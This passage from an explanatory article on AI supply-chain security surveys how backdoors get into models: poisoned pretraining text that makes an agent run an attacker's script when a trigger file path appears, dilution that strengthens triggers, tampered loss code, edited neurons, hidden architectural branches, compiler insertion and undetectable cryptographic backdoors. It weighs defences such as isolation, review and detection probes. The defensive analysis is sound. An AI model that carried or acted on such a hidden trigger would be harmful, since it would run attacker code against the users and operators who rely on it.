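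However, producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic considers it unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

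### What the 2026 experiments added

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, investigated both these questions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. A backdoored agent would respond to the trigger by downloading and running the attacker's script.

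The backdoor survived, and when given 32 attempts at each request containing the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the requests. The most effective poison stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, while sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour achieved only 3.2 per cent. Such prose is harder to filter because it looks like any other technical document.

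These experiments do not show that 250 documents could produce such an agent. A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20 to 1.4 per cent. Each level was tested in one training run. Producing dangerous behaviour may therefore take many more poisoned documents than producing gibberish.

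The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that they were, with the smallest model issuing the command for only 13.1 per cent of requests. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for text planted in public discussions to make models favour a particular name. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two experiments planted different behaviours in models far smaller than today's best, so they don't establish what would happen at the largest sizes.

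Adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simple statistical model. Suppose every poisoned example involves the same task, contains the same phrase and shows the same bad behaviour. A model trained only on these examples tends to connect the behaviour with the task. If the company adds clean examples of that task without the phrase, the phrase predicts the behaviour better than the task does, and it becomes a trigger.

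In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on programming tests under a particular instruction. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7 per cent, the same as before training. When they were mixed with clean data and made up a fifth of the total, the rate under that instruction rose to 16 per cent. The accompanying paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), reports that the effect almost disappears when the data is all clean or all poisoned.

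The effect was modest, and the researchers worked with small models and datasets they had constructed. Still, it exposes a weakness in the email company's quarantine. Two datasets can each pass their tests but produce a backdoor when combined, so the company should also test models trained on the final mixture.

### Backdoors from training code, architecture and compilers

An attacker who can't influence the data may be able to alter the training code. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that changing the code that calculates the loss is enough to plant a backdoor. The altered code copies training examples in memory, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's labels. It then combines two losses:

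total loss = a × loss on the real examples + b × loss on the altered copies

The code chooses a and b so that the model learns the backdoor but stays accurate on ordinary inputs. The attacker doesn't need to see the data or the finished model. A malicious package could do this inside the email company's training job without a network connection, and the dataset's hash would still match.

*Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how Microsoft's researchers planted a backdoor without any training, by editing fewer than ten neurons in a model that can act as an agent. These neurons had rarely been active before, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique,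 which requires permission to alter the stored weights.

Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a model's architecture. In the experiment by Langford and colleagues, a hidden branch survived complete retraining, while an ordinary backdoor worked less than 2 per cent of the time after retraining. The survey by Childress and colleagues also describes branches that attack other users. Services often process several people's requests in one batch, and a hidden branch can let one person read or change another's answer. A commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in public models, but nobody has publicly shown that these can be triggered.

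An attacker can also add a backdoor after training, through the machine-learning compiler that translates a finished model into code for a particular processor. The ImpNet attack inserts a trigger detector during this translation, much as Thompson's compiler added a backdoor to the login program. The training data, training code and original weights are clean, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. According to Childress and colleagues, finding the trigger would require reverse-engineering the compiled code.

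The email company could make such a backdoor harder to exploit by running the compiled model beside the uncompiled one and holding back any email on which they disagree. Rounding would cause some harmless disagreements, and running both models would roughly double the computation needed. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but hardly for a large language model.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

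Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even better inspection can't find every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their attacker trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. The classifier h gives each input x one of two answers, +1 or −1. With the key, the attacker can change any x slightly into x′ so that

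h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier h from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

One version of the theorem applies to every training method. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the classifier, which flips the answer when an input contains a valid signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Under that assumption, someone without the signing key cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with the backdoored classifier's full description. But the backdoor's existence is provably hidden only from testers who send inputs and read the answers. Someone who inspects the classifier's structure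 may notice the signature check.

The stronger version hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It covers a simple kind of classifier with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws every gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to x shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and so reverses the answer. An inspector could detect this only by solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve the hardest cases of these problems.

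The theorem rules out a detector that works for every model, but it doesn't prove that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The stronger version keeps the random part of the classifier fixed, whereas training a language model adjusts nearly all its weights over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call that version a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They expect backdoors from poisoned data to usually leave detectable traces.

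In the stronger version, the attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeats the training with those numbers will get the same backdoored weights and report a match. A customer who outsources training should therefore choose the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. A user can run the classifier on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and average the answers, which may cancel the attacker's small change. This works only if the user knows roughly how large that change could be, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

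### When an insider approves the change

An insider may not need such sophisticated methods. Suppose one of the email company's four developers edits the data-preparation script so that complaints mentioning a certain product count as questions. The platform receives an authorised change, builds it in a fresh environment and signs an accurate record of the build.

Two-person review prevents any developer from making such a change alone. SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to each change, and signed records let others confirm that they did. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four developers has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile or losing control of their account in a given year. If these risks are independent, there is a 3.9 per cent chance that this happens to at least one of them, but only a 0.06 per cent chance that it happens to two or more.

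Requiring a second approval is at least as useful against stolen accounts as against dishonest staff. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a malicious change that reached one of Microsoft's repositories in June through a contributor's compromised account. The change added configuration files that stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in certain coding tools. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in response. A second reviewer has a chance to stop a change like this if they examine configuration files as carefully as code.

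If two people collude, the source record will correctly show two approvals for a hostile change. One person with two accounts can produce the same record. The company can make this harder by checking the identity behind every account and picking reviewers at random, though random selection does little among four people.

An honest reviewer can also miss the problem. In a study cited by Childress and colleagues, only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch in a model's architecture. If each reviewer independently had that chance of noticing it, two honest reviewers would both miss it about 40 per cent of the time.

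Data is harder still to review. Suppose an employee deliberately mislabels 250 of the company's 20,000 training emails. A colleague who relabels a random sample of 500 will probably come across about six of them. But if honest people disagree on 5 per cent of emails, the sample will also contain about 25 ordinary disagreements, and the six may not stand out. The company should record who labelled each email to see whether one person's disagreements follow a pattern.

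### How far isolation still helps

Supporters of isolation can reply that it limits who can make a hostile change and preserves evidence for an investigation. The table shows how this reply applies to each attack, assuming the company isolates its builds and keeps copies of their inputs.

| Attack | Who can still carry it out | What an investigator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Anyone whose pages enter the dataset | The stored dataset |
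| Altered loss calculation | Package publishers and people who can change the training code | Package versions and source history |
| Hidden branch in the architecture | Whoever supplies the model or its code | The model's structure |
| Compiler backdoor | Whoever supplies or alters the compiler | The stored compiler and a second compilation |
| Edited weights | Anyone with write access to the weights | Differences from the original weights |
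| Rigged random numbers | Whoever runs the training | Very little, unless someone else chose the numbers |
| Hostile change with valid approvals | Authorised staff working together | The names of the author and approvers |

The case for isolation is strongest for edited weights. The attack Microsoft describes needs a compromised account, pipeline or storage system, and separate environments with narrow credentials give an attacker fewer of these to use. Isolation also stops a hostile package in one job from altering the training code or compiler in another. It does not protect against poisoned web text, because the attacker doesn't need access to the build.

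Destroying an ephemeral environment also destroys any traces the attacker left there, so investigators can examine only what the platform copied out first. A hermetic build at least leaves a complete list of inputs, but the list is little use if the original files are gone. The company should therefore archive each release's packages, tools and data.

### How well other controls work

Data lineage, a record of where each training example came from and which models used it, helps most after someone has found a problem. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the email company can remove that supplier's emails and retrain within hours. Lineage doesn't reveal which examples are bad, and it usually doesn't cover the data used to train the base model.

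Ordinary behavioural tests can find general faults but often miss backdoors. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary email in 100,000, a test on 2,000 emails has a 2 per cent chance of including it. Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to do so.

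Some tools try to discover the trigger. A scanner that Microsoft released in 2026 makes a model generate text and searches it for memorised fragments of poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a difficult task the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models tested. It may miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor involving Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

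Other researchers examine a model's internal activity while it runs, using simple classifiers called probes. In controlled experiments, the probes ranked cases where the model was about to misbehave above ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time. They may not work as well on other kinds of model or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

Detecting a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that detected known triggers almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the resulting behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal activity in a direction taken from a published probe, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions.

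Inspecting weights works best when the inspector has a trustworthy original to compare them with. Fine-tuning normally changes many weights a little, whereas Microsoft's edits made large changes to a few groups of weights. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits when the researchers asked them to look, but Microsoft considers detection reliable only with the unmodified weights. The email company can easily compare its tuned model with the base model it downloaded, but this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

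Because none of these checks can prove that a model is clean, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the model can do in use. The email company's program should accept only three answers from the model: complaint, order or question. A backdoor could then misdirect a customer's email but not run a command. A model that acts as an agent can do more harm, so it needs the same limits as a coding agent.
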